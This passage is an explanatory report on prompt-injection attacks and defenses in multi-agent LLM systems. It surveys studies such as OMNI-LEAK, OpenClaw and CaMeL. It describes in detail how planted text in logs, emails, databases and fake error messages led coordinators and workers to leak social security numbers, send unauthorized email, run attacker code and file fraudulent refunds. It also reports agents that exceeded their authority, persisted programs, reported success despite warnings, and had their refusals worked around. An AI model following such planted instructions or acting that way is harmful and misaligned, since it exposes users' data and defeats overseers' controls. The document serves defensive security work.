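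Red Hat gives each data source its own worker. The metrics worker can connect to the metrics system and the log worker to the log store. The runbook worker has read-only files and no connection to live systems. All three can also contact the server that runs their language model. Each works in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment with its own files and network rules. The system deletes the sandbox when the worker finishes.

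Red Hat argues that without these sandboxes, splitting the agent would improve the quality of its work but not its security. In a shared container, the metrics worker could read customer data that the log worker had loaded into memory, and each worker could use credentials that an earlier one had left behind.

The coordinator, Claude, runs in Anthropic's cloud and receives only the workers' summaries. In the demonstration, the log worker reported 3,400 occurrences of one error without including the customers' requests. The coordinator combined this with a jump in response times and a similar past incident, and recommended reversing a recent software update. Red Hat warns that the tasks given to workers can also leak data. A request for logs about a named customer reveals that customer's identity to the coordinator's provider, so Red Hat recommends asking for logs from a time window instead.

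Red Hat says a poisoned log entry can damage only one sandbox, but the log worker's reply could still carry customer data or an instruction to the coordinator. The coordinator also has a tool of its own, since it assigns tasks by running shell commands. The demonstration used real sandboxes and network rules with simulated data. Red Hat confirmed that a sandbox blocked a connection its policy did not allow, but did not report testing an attack on the whole system.

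### The OpenClaw experiment

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured what happens when the agent that reads mail cannot send it. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorized messages while it summarized mail. From 461,640 submissions, they selected 22,899 different texts that had worked in the challenge's first phase. Against a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 649 of these texts (2.83%) succeeded.

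They then tried those 649 against three defenses. In the first, a single agent wrote its summary in JSON, with named fields for the sender, subject, a summary of the body and action items, but it kept the tool for sending mail. The second used two agents. A reader saw the messages and could only store a summary, while an actor could send mail but saw only the summary. The third combined the two agents with the JSON summary.

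| Scenario | Attacks | Structured output alone | Reader and actor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of two emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summary of ten emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten emails with document retrieval | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with theft of budget figures | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

Dividing the tools made a far larger difference than changing the summary's format. The single agent still held the sending tool, so an attack that persuaded the agent could make it use that tool whatever the format. The reader had no sending tool, so the attacker had to influence the actor through the summary. Two attacks did this without structured output, and none succeeded in 649 attempts with it. That difference is too small to show how much the format added, and having no successes doesn't mean that the risk is zero.

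In the combined design, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. Cheng and Tsao suggest that it arrived without the persuasive framing that made it work, but they admit that an attacker who could fit a usable instruction into the fields might succeed. The system also checked for email addresses, tool calls and common attack phrases, but they set this check to record matches without blocking them, so it can't explain the result.

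All 649 attacks had already succeeded against the single agent, so the 100% attack success rate against it is a result of how the attacks were selected. Models respond differently from run to run, and some of these attacks might have failed on a second try against the same agent. Part of the drop in the success rate may therefore have nothing to do with the defense.

Nobody had adapted the attacks to the new design, either. Willison's post also summarizes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could keep revising their attempts. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defenses, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero. Against Cheng and Tsao's design, an adaptive attacker could look for text that still persuades the actor after it has been summarized.

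The reader also passed its summary straight to the actor, without a coordinator. The experiment supports separating tools, but it doesn't measure how often a coordinator would turn a malicious reply into a new order. Cheng and Tsao didn't report how well the divided system did its ordinary work.

The acting agent has to use more of what strangers wrote when it fixes a reported software bug than when it summarizes mail, because the bug report explains what is wrong. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless makes the same division. One agent reads the report but cannot run commands. The other can run commands and edit the code but cannot read the report, and works from short hints sent by the first. The security of this design depends heavily on what a hint can contain.

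### What a new worker inherits

Careful scoping has no effect if the software gives each new worker a copy of its parent's access. *When Child Inherits* found that in OpenClaw version 3.13, a subagent received every installed tool by default, except those for managing sessions. It could also receive its parent's chat history and instructions, and fall back on its parent's logins. Cheng and Tsao gave their reader and actor separate tool lists on the same platform, so workers can be isolated on OpenClaw, even though they are not by default.

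The paper demonstrated four problems, using a largely default setup with command-line access switched on:

- The researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw a keyword. A subagent created only to tell jokes about history did the same when they gave it the keyword.
- A subagent with an unrelated task ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login. Nothing in the platform stopped it.
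- The main agent recorded a file as safe, and a subagent then changed the file. The record still called it safe.
- A subagent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped another that was tracking them, although it had no authority over it.

Because of the first problem, an injection in the coordinator's context can enter every worker that receives a copy of that context, without the attacker planting it again. Removing the injection from the coordinator later does not remove it from the copies. Even a joke-telling worker would be dangerous to the firm if it started with the coordinator's full history and a command line.

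The researchers reproduced the problems with models from five other vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, and concluded that changing the model would not help. The tests show what a compromised subagent could do, but not how easily an attacker could compromise one, since the researchers gave the instructions themselves. They report no success rates, and later versions of OpenClaw may behave differently.

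Two other platforms, Agent Zero and Hermes, passed less on to their subagents because each subagent starts from a prompt written for its role. But neither platform enforced a list of tools for each role. The paper attributes their better results mainly to missing features, so an update that adds those features could introduce the same problems.

The paper proposes a registry that would record each worker's permitted tools when the worker starts. Ordinary code would check every call against the registry, and nobody could extend the list while the worker runs. A worker could stop only workers it had started. To limit what a new worker inherits from its parent's memory, the software would label each part of the parent's context and copy only the parts that the new worker's role may see. A shared log would record corrections and withdrawals, so that workers could check whether what they had copied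 was still valid. The labels would have to be accurate, and the paper leaves that problem to future work. It describes how the fixes should block its four attacks but does not measure how well they work.

The firm's design requires a change to one of the registry's rules. In the paper, a parent may not grant a tool it does not hold, which prevents a worker from gaining more power than its parent. Under this rule, a coordinator with no tools could not start a useful worker. The registry would instead have to check each grant against a list the firm had approved for that worker's role, and the coordinator should not be able to edit that list.

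## Limiting what the coordinator can order

An approved list of workers and tools limits the powers available in the system, but the coordinator still chooses when to use them. Taking away the coordinator's own tools helps, but the firm also has to limit which of the coordinator's orders the surrounding software will carry out.

### What removing the coordinator's tools achieves

A coordinator without tools cannot open a web page or read a file, so an attacker's text can reach it only through a worker, which may drop or reword it. The coordinator also cannot send mail or run a command, so an attacker who takes it over can do harm only through the tasks it assigns and the answer it gives the user. That answer could contain a false figure or a link that leaks data when the user clicks it.

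Because the coordinator can act only by assigning tasks to workers, the firm can put its checks in one place. Each task is a function call that the surrounding software carries out, and ordinary code can refuse it. If the coordinator could also run shell commands, as the sample coordinator in Claude Code's manual can, one command could read a file and upload it without involving a worker, and a check on tasks would miss it.

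The case for giving the coordinator no tools rests on this reasoning. None of the experiments below compares the same system with and without coordinator tools, though several show what an attacker can do through the coordinator's orders alone.

Even without an attacker, a coordinator can expose data by putting too much information into a task. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 33 commercial models on writing instructions for workers in 110 scenarios, where each worker should receive only what its role requires. The models struggled, giving workers information meant for other roles and leaving out context they needed. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which is strong at coding, made such mistakes. The firm's coordinator might tell the web reader what the firm paid last year, although the web reader needs only the item names. A task form with a field for item names would be safer than free text because code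 can check it.

### The confused deputy

A coordinator that follows planted text is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. David C compares language models to such programs. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to send its debugging output to a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

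In a multi-agent system, the deputy is an agent that has a permission and accepts a request from an agent that lacks it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes language models as especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. So the firm's mail sender would probably treat a task from the coordinator as legitimate, no matter who first suggested it.

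*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how an orchestrator could cause a payment that the user never authorized. A user asks the orchestrator to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one of the messages contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance worker without the restriction that the user authorized only reading. The finance worker has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. The service receives the agent's identity but no record that a stranger's email caused the call.

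One common remedy is to make agents act with the user's permissions instead of their own. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent with access to it for everyone's salary. Checking the employee's permissions would stop this. The same check would not help if a stranger planted the request and a manager triggered it, because the manager has full access to the database.

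The user can also be the attacker. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a demonstration energy-management system on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building agents. Posing as an ordinary user, the researchers got the supervisor to pass their instructions unchanged to a worker that handled solar panels, and the worker filed a fraudulent refund ticket. Unit 42 reports no success rates and found no flaw in Bedrock. The researchers had left Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks off, and it stopped these attacks when they turned it on.

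### OMNI-LEAK

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a coordinator without tools of its own. The coordinator could only call two workers, a database worker that turned questions into database queries and a notification worker that sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. The database worker could open the private table only for users with the right privileges. When anyone else asked, it could not see that the table existed.

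The attacker had no such privileges but could get text into the public table, for example as a junior employee or through a complaint that the company's software filed automatically. The attack had four steps:

1. A privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in.
2. The database worker read the planted text in the department field and fetched the social security numbers as well.
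3. Its reply gave the coordinator the numbers and an instruction to send them to an outside address.
4. The coordinator passed this to the notification worker, which sent the email.

The access control worked as designed throughout, because the privileged user was entitled to see the private table.

Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attack texts, one for an attacker who knew the database's structure and one for an attacker who didn't. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the right data reached the right address. The table gives the expected number of user questions per leak, calculated as runs divided by leaks, rounded up. Each range covers the three database sizes.

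| Model running all the agents | Attacker knows the structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| gpt-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No leaks | No leaks |

A few values differ in the paper's appendix, which has 13 instead of 9 for gpt-4.1-mini with the largest database.

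Employees ask the questions, so the attacker only has to plant the text once and wait. Naik and colleagues calculate that at a company of 100 people who each ask one question a day, even one leak in 500 questions could expose the data within five days. Employees could not rely on wrong answers to reveal the attack, because the four models that leaked still answered the user's question correctly in 62% to 91% of runs with the planted text in place.

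The figures are averages over all ten texts, so an attacker who knew which text worked best would need fewer questions. Against gpt-4.1, three of the texts almost never worked, while another caused a leak every 9 to 25 questions.

In the logs, claude-sonnet-4 often identified the planted text as suspicious. It had no leaks in 3,000 runs, but if the runs were independent, its true leak rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Other attack texts might also have worked better.

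### When the resistant model failed

Claude-sonnet-4 did leak data in another version of the experiment. Naik and colleagues removed the notification worker and changed the attack's goal to copying the private data into the public table. A leak took 9 to 12 questions when the attacker knew the structure of the database and 78 to 500 when the attacker didn't.

The attack texts were otherwise almost identical. Naik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model to recognize phishing, so that an unfamiliar email address exposed the first attack, but they did not test this. A model that resists one kind of theft may therefore not resist another.

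The coordinator gave no protection in this version. With the database worker alone, claude-sonnet-4 leaked once every 10 to 15 questions when the attacker knew the structure, and never when the attacker didn't. The worker could both read the private table and write to the public one, so the attack needed no order from the coordinator. Read-only access to the database would have prevented the copying.

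Naik and colleagues also tested whether a resistant coordinator can protect weaker workers. When claude-sonnet-4 coordinated workers running on gpt-4.1-mini, data leaked every 6 to 16 questions. The database worker had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, hiding its purpose, so the coordinator did not detect the attack. Rewording by a worker can therefore either help or hinder an attacker.

The reverse arrangement, with gpt-4.1-mini coordinating workers that ran on claude-sonnet-4, did much better. Four of the six test conditions had no leaks, and the other two had one leak per 84 questions and one per 250. If the firm can afford a more resistant model for only some of its agents, these results favor giving it to the workers that read strangers' text.

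All five models date from 2025, and the paper has no results for later ones. It tested no defenses either.

### Hijacking through error reports

A year earlier, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that an attacker can redirect a system by imitating a status report. Agents exchange data, such as file contents, and messages about how the work is going, which an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. In the attack, a file or web page contains what looks like an error message. The worker that opens it reports a problem, and the orchestrator tries to solve it by ordering another agent to run the attacker's code.

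The tests covered three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) and four models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Each variant paired one of three styles of error message with one of two wordings of the user's request, and was run ten times. In the main web attack, the malicious code ran in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator, and in every attempt for one combination. Three older styles of prompt injection almost never worked against the same systems.

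The attack worked even with models that refuse a plain request. Systems running GPT-4o never complied when Triedman and colleagues directly asked them to open a connection that would give an outsider control of the computer. But they ran the same kind of code in 58% to 90% of attempts when it arrived through the fake error.

A refusal by one worker did not always end the attack. In one Crew AI run, a manager that described itself as having no tools delegated reading the file. The worker that could run code noted the risk and tried a harmless substitute, but the system then returned to the original file and ran it. In other runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the malicious code but reported success, and the orchestrator ordered it to run the code. The firm's software should therefore pass a worker's refusal on to the user instead of letting the coordinator try to work around it.

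### Misleading worker identities

An attacker may also be able to influence which worker the coordinator chooses. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) studied this with newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. The coordinator could not change any files itself. It chose among four workers, three that served the user and one that had a harmful goal. Each worker had a label showing, for example, its model or whether it came from the same model family as the coordinator. In some tasks the labels were false.

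Mao and colleagues ran the benchmark's 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of an orchestrator model and a harness (the software that runs the agents), which gave 27,826 valid runs. The orchestrator obtained the harmful worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined the system's final action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's examples, the mix of models behind the workers changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

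When one worker contradicted another worker's harmful response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72.0% of runs on average, with a range from 48.0% to 100%. Asking all four workers reduced how often the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the spread of the risk through the system fell by only five percentage points. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs, and its agreement with experts on a sample of 96 was good but not perfect.

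Mao and colleagues tested three defenses with the model Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the final harm score rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Proving that labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, perhaps because it made a harmful worker more believable. Requiring a check before any change helped in two harnesses but made most measurements worse in the third, because that harness often failed to return the safer workers' responses.

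The firm's four workers do different jobs, so a false label on the web reader would not normally lead the coordinator to give it a task meant for the mail sender. The risk is greater when several workers could do the same job or when outside companies supply some of them. Even at this firm, the descriptions that the coordinator reads should come from a file that no agent can edit. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* found that instructions hidden in tool descriptions succeeded in 42% of attempts against older models.

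### Four ways to limit orders

The firm can fix the plan before any worker reads outside text, have ordinary code check each call against rules, tie the system's authority to the user's request, or ask a person to approve. The table applies each defense to the two OMNI-LEAK attacks. Its verdicts are inferences from how the defenses work, because none of the studies described here tested them on that system.

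| Remedy | Would it stop the email? | Would it stop the copying to the public table? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Yes, if the question didn't call for an email | No, because one worker does everything | The coordinator can't add a step when it learns something new |
| Rules on calls | Only if they cover the data or the recipient | Yes, if they also cover the worker's own tool calls | Someone has to write rules and handle exceptions |
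| Authority tied to the request | Yes, if the grant excludes private data or email | Yes, if it excludes private data or writing | A legitimate task fails if the grant is too narrow |
| Human approval | Probably, if the person sees the recipient and the full text | Only if changes to the database need approval | Delays and tired reviewers |

#### Fixing the plan

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute. The agent lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the software then refuses any call that isn't on the list. For a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the plan would be to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can change the email's contents.

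In OMNI-LEAK, answering a question about Mark's department requires one task for the database worker and a response to the user. The plan is fixed before the worker's reply arrives with a request to send an email, so the request cannot add a step. The worker might still fetch the private data and include it in its reply, but the user who receives the answer is allowed to see that data.

If the user does ask for an email, the plan has to include the notification worker, so the firm also needs to protect the choice of recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that untrusted text can still influence who receives a planned message and what it contains. The firm could have ordinary code take a supplier's address from its records instead of letting the coordinator copy one from a worker's reply. Even then, an attacker might get private data into a message to the right supplier.

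The plan must also be specific to the request. One of the AutoGen set-ups that Triedman and colleagues tested called its agents in a fixed order, which included the agent that could run code even when the user's request didn't need it. The web attack still worked in 58% of attempts on average.

How much flexibility this removes depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email assistant, because the contents of messages rarely need to change the sequence of steps. The plan must still allow for an unknown number of recipients, for example when a user wants to tell all regular collaborators about a vacation. A database agent loses more, because it can no longer look at a result, decide that it doesn't answer the question and write another query. Red Hat's investigation of a failed checkout would have the same problem, since the contents of the logs may determine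 where to look next.

The firm could let the coordinator repeat or skip planned steps but require the user's consent to add a new one. If the coordinator could write a new plan without that consent after reading the replies, an attacker's text could influence the plan.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to this pattern, adds a check of the plan against fixed security policies before anything runs. It calls the pattern "no panacea". A fixed plan does not protect against a malicious request, such as the one in Unit 42's test, because the coordinator plans what the attacker asked for.

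#### Checking calls with ordinary code

Another option is to let the coordinator decide as it goes, but to check every order before it takes effect. For example, once the web reader has replied, the firm might allow the mail sender to write only to addresses already in the firm's records. Ordinary code can enforce this rule without interpreting the reply.

A rule based only on the order of calls would not have stopped OMNI-LEAK. The notification worker's job is to send people information from the database, so calling it after the database worker is normal. The rule has to be based on what kind of data is moving and where it is going. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) takes this approach with SEAgent, which tracks the flow of information between agents and tools in a graph and applies rules based on their attributes. Ji and Wu report that SEAgent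 blocked several kinds of attack, including a multi-agent form of the confused deputy, with few false alarms.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* suggests how much such checks might help. In its six-agent test system, attacks that made the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent succeeded in 32% of attempts. A monitor that compared messages with a graph of permitted flows reduced the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 4.5%, while restricting each role's tools reduced it only to 16%. Together with two further defenses, these measures added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. The attackers did not adapt their texts to the defenses. The monitor also ran alongside the agents instead of holding each message until it was checked, so it might notice a bad order only after a worker had carried it out.

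For this reason, Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC* for checking firm prohibitions before an action is carried out. In a simulated purchasing task, no forbidden actions occurred when the rules were exact, and violations increased with the errors in the checks. The simulation tests the mechanism but gives little evidence of how well people would write the rules. The firm would have to decide, for instance, whether the mail sender may write to a new customer who isn't in its records yet.

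#### Tying authority to the request

The firm could work out what each request needs and refuse everything else, instead of writing general rules. *DelegateGuard* (2026) does this with a trusted component that turns the user's authorization into a grant. The grant specifies the request's purpose, the kinds of data and operations allowed, where data may go, and how many times agents may pass work on. An agent that delegates a task can narrow the grant but not widen it.

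A worker can receive at most the permissions that appear in both the original grant and the coordinator's request for the task. For the question about Mark's department, the grant might allow only reading the public table and answering the user. Planted text could make the coordinator request permission to read private data and send an email, but the worker would get neither permission because the grant doesn't include them.

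This approach works with a coordinator that has no tools, as long as the grant stays in ordinary code and the coordinator cannot change it. When a request needs no email, the grant has the same effect as removing the tool for sending mail, but other requests can still use the mail sender.

Tracing each action back to a person is not enough by itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic proof that every agent's authority comes from a grant by a human. In OMNI-LEAK, that proof would correctly identify the privileged user who asked about Mark, but the email would still go out if that user's grant covered everything the user was allowed to do.

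The grant is hard to write. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that agents choose their tool calls while they work, so nobody knows the full sequence in advance. Software that predicts permissions from the user's request, as CAPMAS does, will sometimes leave out one the task needs. The firm would then have to let the task fail or ask the user for more authority. A vague request such as "deal with this supplier" would probably lead to either a grant too broad to protect much or a series of questions.

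#### Asking a person

A person asked to approve an email sending social security numbers to an unknown account would probably refuse. This check works only if the software shows the actual recipient and the full message, not the coordinator's description of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user may miss data hidden in invisible characters, and they expect tired or overloaded reviewers to approve unsafe actions.

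How often the software asks for approval also matters. The paper describes approval as a small burden for a desktop email assistant, because the user expects to send a message and can read it first. Approval is much harder through a voice interface. The paper describes approving every step as impractical for an agent that makes many database queries.

Approval has to come before the action. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the orchestrator sometimes consulted all four workers and received contradicting evidence. In those cases, the risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when it came later. Once a harmful action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases. The firm could let messages to known suppliers go out automatically when the request calls for them, and hold any message to a new address until an employee has read it.

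## Choosing what workers may send back

In OMNI-LEAK, the attacker's instruction reached the coordinator inside an ordinary reply from the database worker. Limits on what the coordinator may order apply only after it has read such a reply. The firm can act earlier by restricting the return channel, which is the route a worker's reply takes and the form it may have. If the form has no room for a sentence, a compromised web reader cannot pass on an instruction.

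### From free text to references

| Form of reply | What an attacker can still pass | What the coordinator can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Anything, including new instructions | No loss |
| Fixed fields that hold free text | Instructions that fit in a field | Use material that has no field |
| Typed values: yes or no, a number, one item from a fixed list | False values | React to something the designer did not foresee |
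| A reference to content the coordinator never reads | Altered content, which reaches whoever opens it | Choose its next step by what the content says |

Fixed fields can restrict replies less than they appear to. With the JSON summary that Cheng and Tsao used, software can reject a reply that lacks a field, but the message body field accepts any sentence, and a command looks natural among the action items.

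A length limit on a text field makes it harder, but not impossible, for an injection to get through. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a separate model convert the documentation into a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion. The coding agent loses the documentation's explanations and examples.

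If workers return only typed values, ordinary code can check the whole reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to CV screening, where a separate model instance reads each CV and returns a score or a number of years of experience. Hidden text in a CV may raise that candidate's score, but it cannot lower anyone else's. This protection requires a separate instance for each document. If the firm's inbox reader processes ten messages at once, one planted message can falsify the answers about all ten.

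Typed values also need size limits, because a very long number or list could encode text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) caps the length of lists for this reason. The firm could likewise set a range for every number.

A reference is a label such as "summary 7". Ordinary code stores the content and gives the coordinator only the label. The coordinator can have the content shown to the user or sent to another worker, but it cannot react to the content itself.

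### Checking all 32 replies

Suppose the web reader has to find out whether a supplier's published price is comparable with its quote, and may only answer yes or no to five questions:

1. Does the page list the item?
2. Does it show a price for the item?
3. Does that price include delivery?
4. Is the item in stock?
5. Does the page offer a discount on larger orders of the item?

Five questions with two possible answers each allow 2⁵ = 32 replies. Ordinary code can reject the 19 that contradict themselves, such as one that reports an item as in stock but not listed on the page. The designer can give each of the other 13 to the coordinator and see what it orders next.

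The coordinator's response may vary from run to run and depends on what the employee asked. The designer should therefore repeat the check with typical requests, or write the next step for each reply into ordinary code. The number of cases grows if the coordinator can ask again. Three rounds of five answers allow 32³ = 32,768 sequences, which a program can still work through. A text field of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 that a standard English keyboard can type, allows more than 10¹⁹⁷ replies.

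None of the 32 replies can carry a new instruction, but any of them can be false. A compromised web reader could make the firm buy from a competitor by reporting that an item is out of stock. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack that selects among the steps a plan already allows "branch steering". The designer should assume that the attacker picks the reply, and ask whether the firm could accept the worst action a reply could trigger. Five yes-or-no fields are too many if one of those actions is an automatic payment.

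Sometimes the attacker gains little from a false value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects invoices and gets a yes or no on whether each file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file accepted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by sending an actual invoice.

### The Dual LLM pattern

References are the central idea of a design by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It has a privileged model, which plans and can request tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller made of ordinary code runs the tools and stores the results. (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this controller the orchestrator, but it is not a coordinator.) A request to summarize the latest email goes as follows:

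1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as variable 1.
3. The controller does so without showing the email to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of variable 1.
5. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as variable 2 and reports that the summary is ready.
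6. The privileged model orders the controller to display variable 2, and the user reads it.

The privileged model plans the whole job from the user's words and the names of two variables. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

In the firm's system, the coordinator would serve as the privileged model, but it would assign tasks to workers instead of requesting tools. Each worker that reads strangers' text would be quarantined.

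The summary can still do harm when it reaches the user. Links and images can leak data, so Willison proposed that the controller show only those whose addresses are on an approved list. The text could also persuade the user to copy encoded data into a website. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it.

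### How CaMeL checks the values

The Dual LLM pattern protects the plan but not the values the plan uses. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The controller then carries out the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker. Checking the form of the reply would not help, since the attacker's address is also valid.

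Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw and designed CaMeL to fix it, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The system works in five steps, according to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
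2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and requires an answer of a certain type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

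Bob's address comes from the notes, so it stays untrusted even if it is well-formed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, reproduces this behavior with an address taken from an email. A policy might let the assistant send documents to known addresses but require it to ask the employee about any other. The assistant would then ask about the attacker's address instead of sending the documents there.

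Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL also checks policies one call at a time, so it detects a missing approval only when it reaches the call that needs it, perhaps after a long job. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, so that a faulty plan can go back to the privileged model for repair. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three further gaps: CaMeL treats the user's prompt as trusted, an attacker can manipulate its output, and information can leak through side channels, such as the time a step takes.

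### When a reply becomes the next task

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave a coordinator and two workers their own CaMeL systems. They ran all three on GPT-5.2, without policies on tool calls, and found that an instruction could still get through.

The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted text in the applicant database. Neither the database worker's planner nor the coordinator's planner saw this text. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary, which contained the text, into the notification worker's task, and a worker treats its task as the user's request. The notification worker's planner therefore trusted the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

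Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this is a general problem. Under mild assumptions, if a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text, some request will let that text change an agent's plan. Protecting each agent separately does not prevent this.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each task into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving planner reads the instruction but sees only the names of the values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the coordinator cannot paste a reply into one by mistake.

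To test this, they divided the tools in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks, among two to four workers under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no defense, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs used a pasted reply. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defense, so the test provides little evidence of how the strongest models would handle better attacks.

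The interpreter also has a known gap. It can fail to track a value's dependence on untrusted text when the text only affects which value the program picks, such as when the program chooses between two prepared sentences based on what an email says.

Both versions of CaMeL reduce the number of tasks that agents complete. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports a 77% success rate for CaMeL on the original AgentDojo tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that separate CaMeL systems lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. With the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

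Most failures happened because an agent's program lacked a step that the agent learned it needed only after seeing a result. In some others, a worker could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one. The coordinator's planner had written its program before the reply arrived, so the program used the wrong data. If workers also had to fill in a yes-or-no field for whether the data match the request, the program could catch ordinary mistakes of this kind.

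### Typed replies in three tests

A coordinator that sees only references cannot base a decision on what a worker found. Jacob and colleagues therefore let a quarantined agent send a privileged agent whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, as well as references. They call this type-directed privilege separation and tested it on three jobs.

- **Shopping.** A product page includes reviews by strangers. The quarantined agent turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews, so one false review has little effect if there are many.
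- **Scheduling.** The quarantined agent reads the other person's emails and returns a list of proposed times, each chosen from fixed slots. A description of the meeting travels by reference.
- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined agent reads a bug report and returns the type of bug, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code, given as file and line numbers. A planner that has never seen the report writes three possible plans. A judge that has seen it picks one, but can return only the number of that plan.

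| Job | Model | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: typed | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

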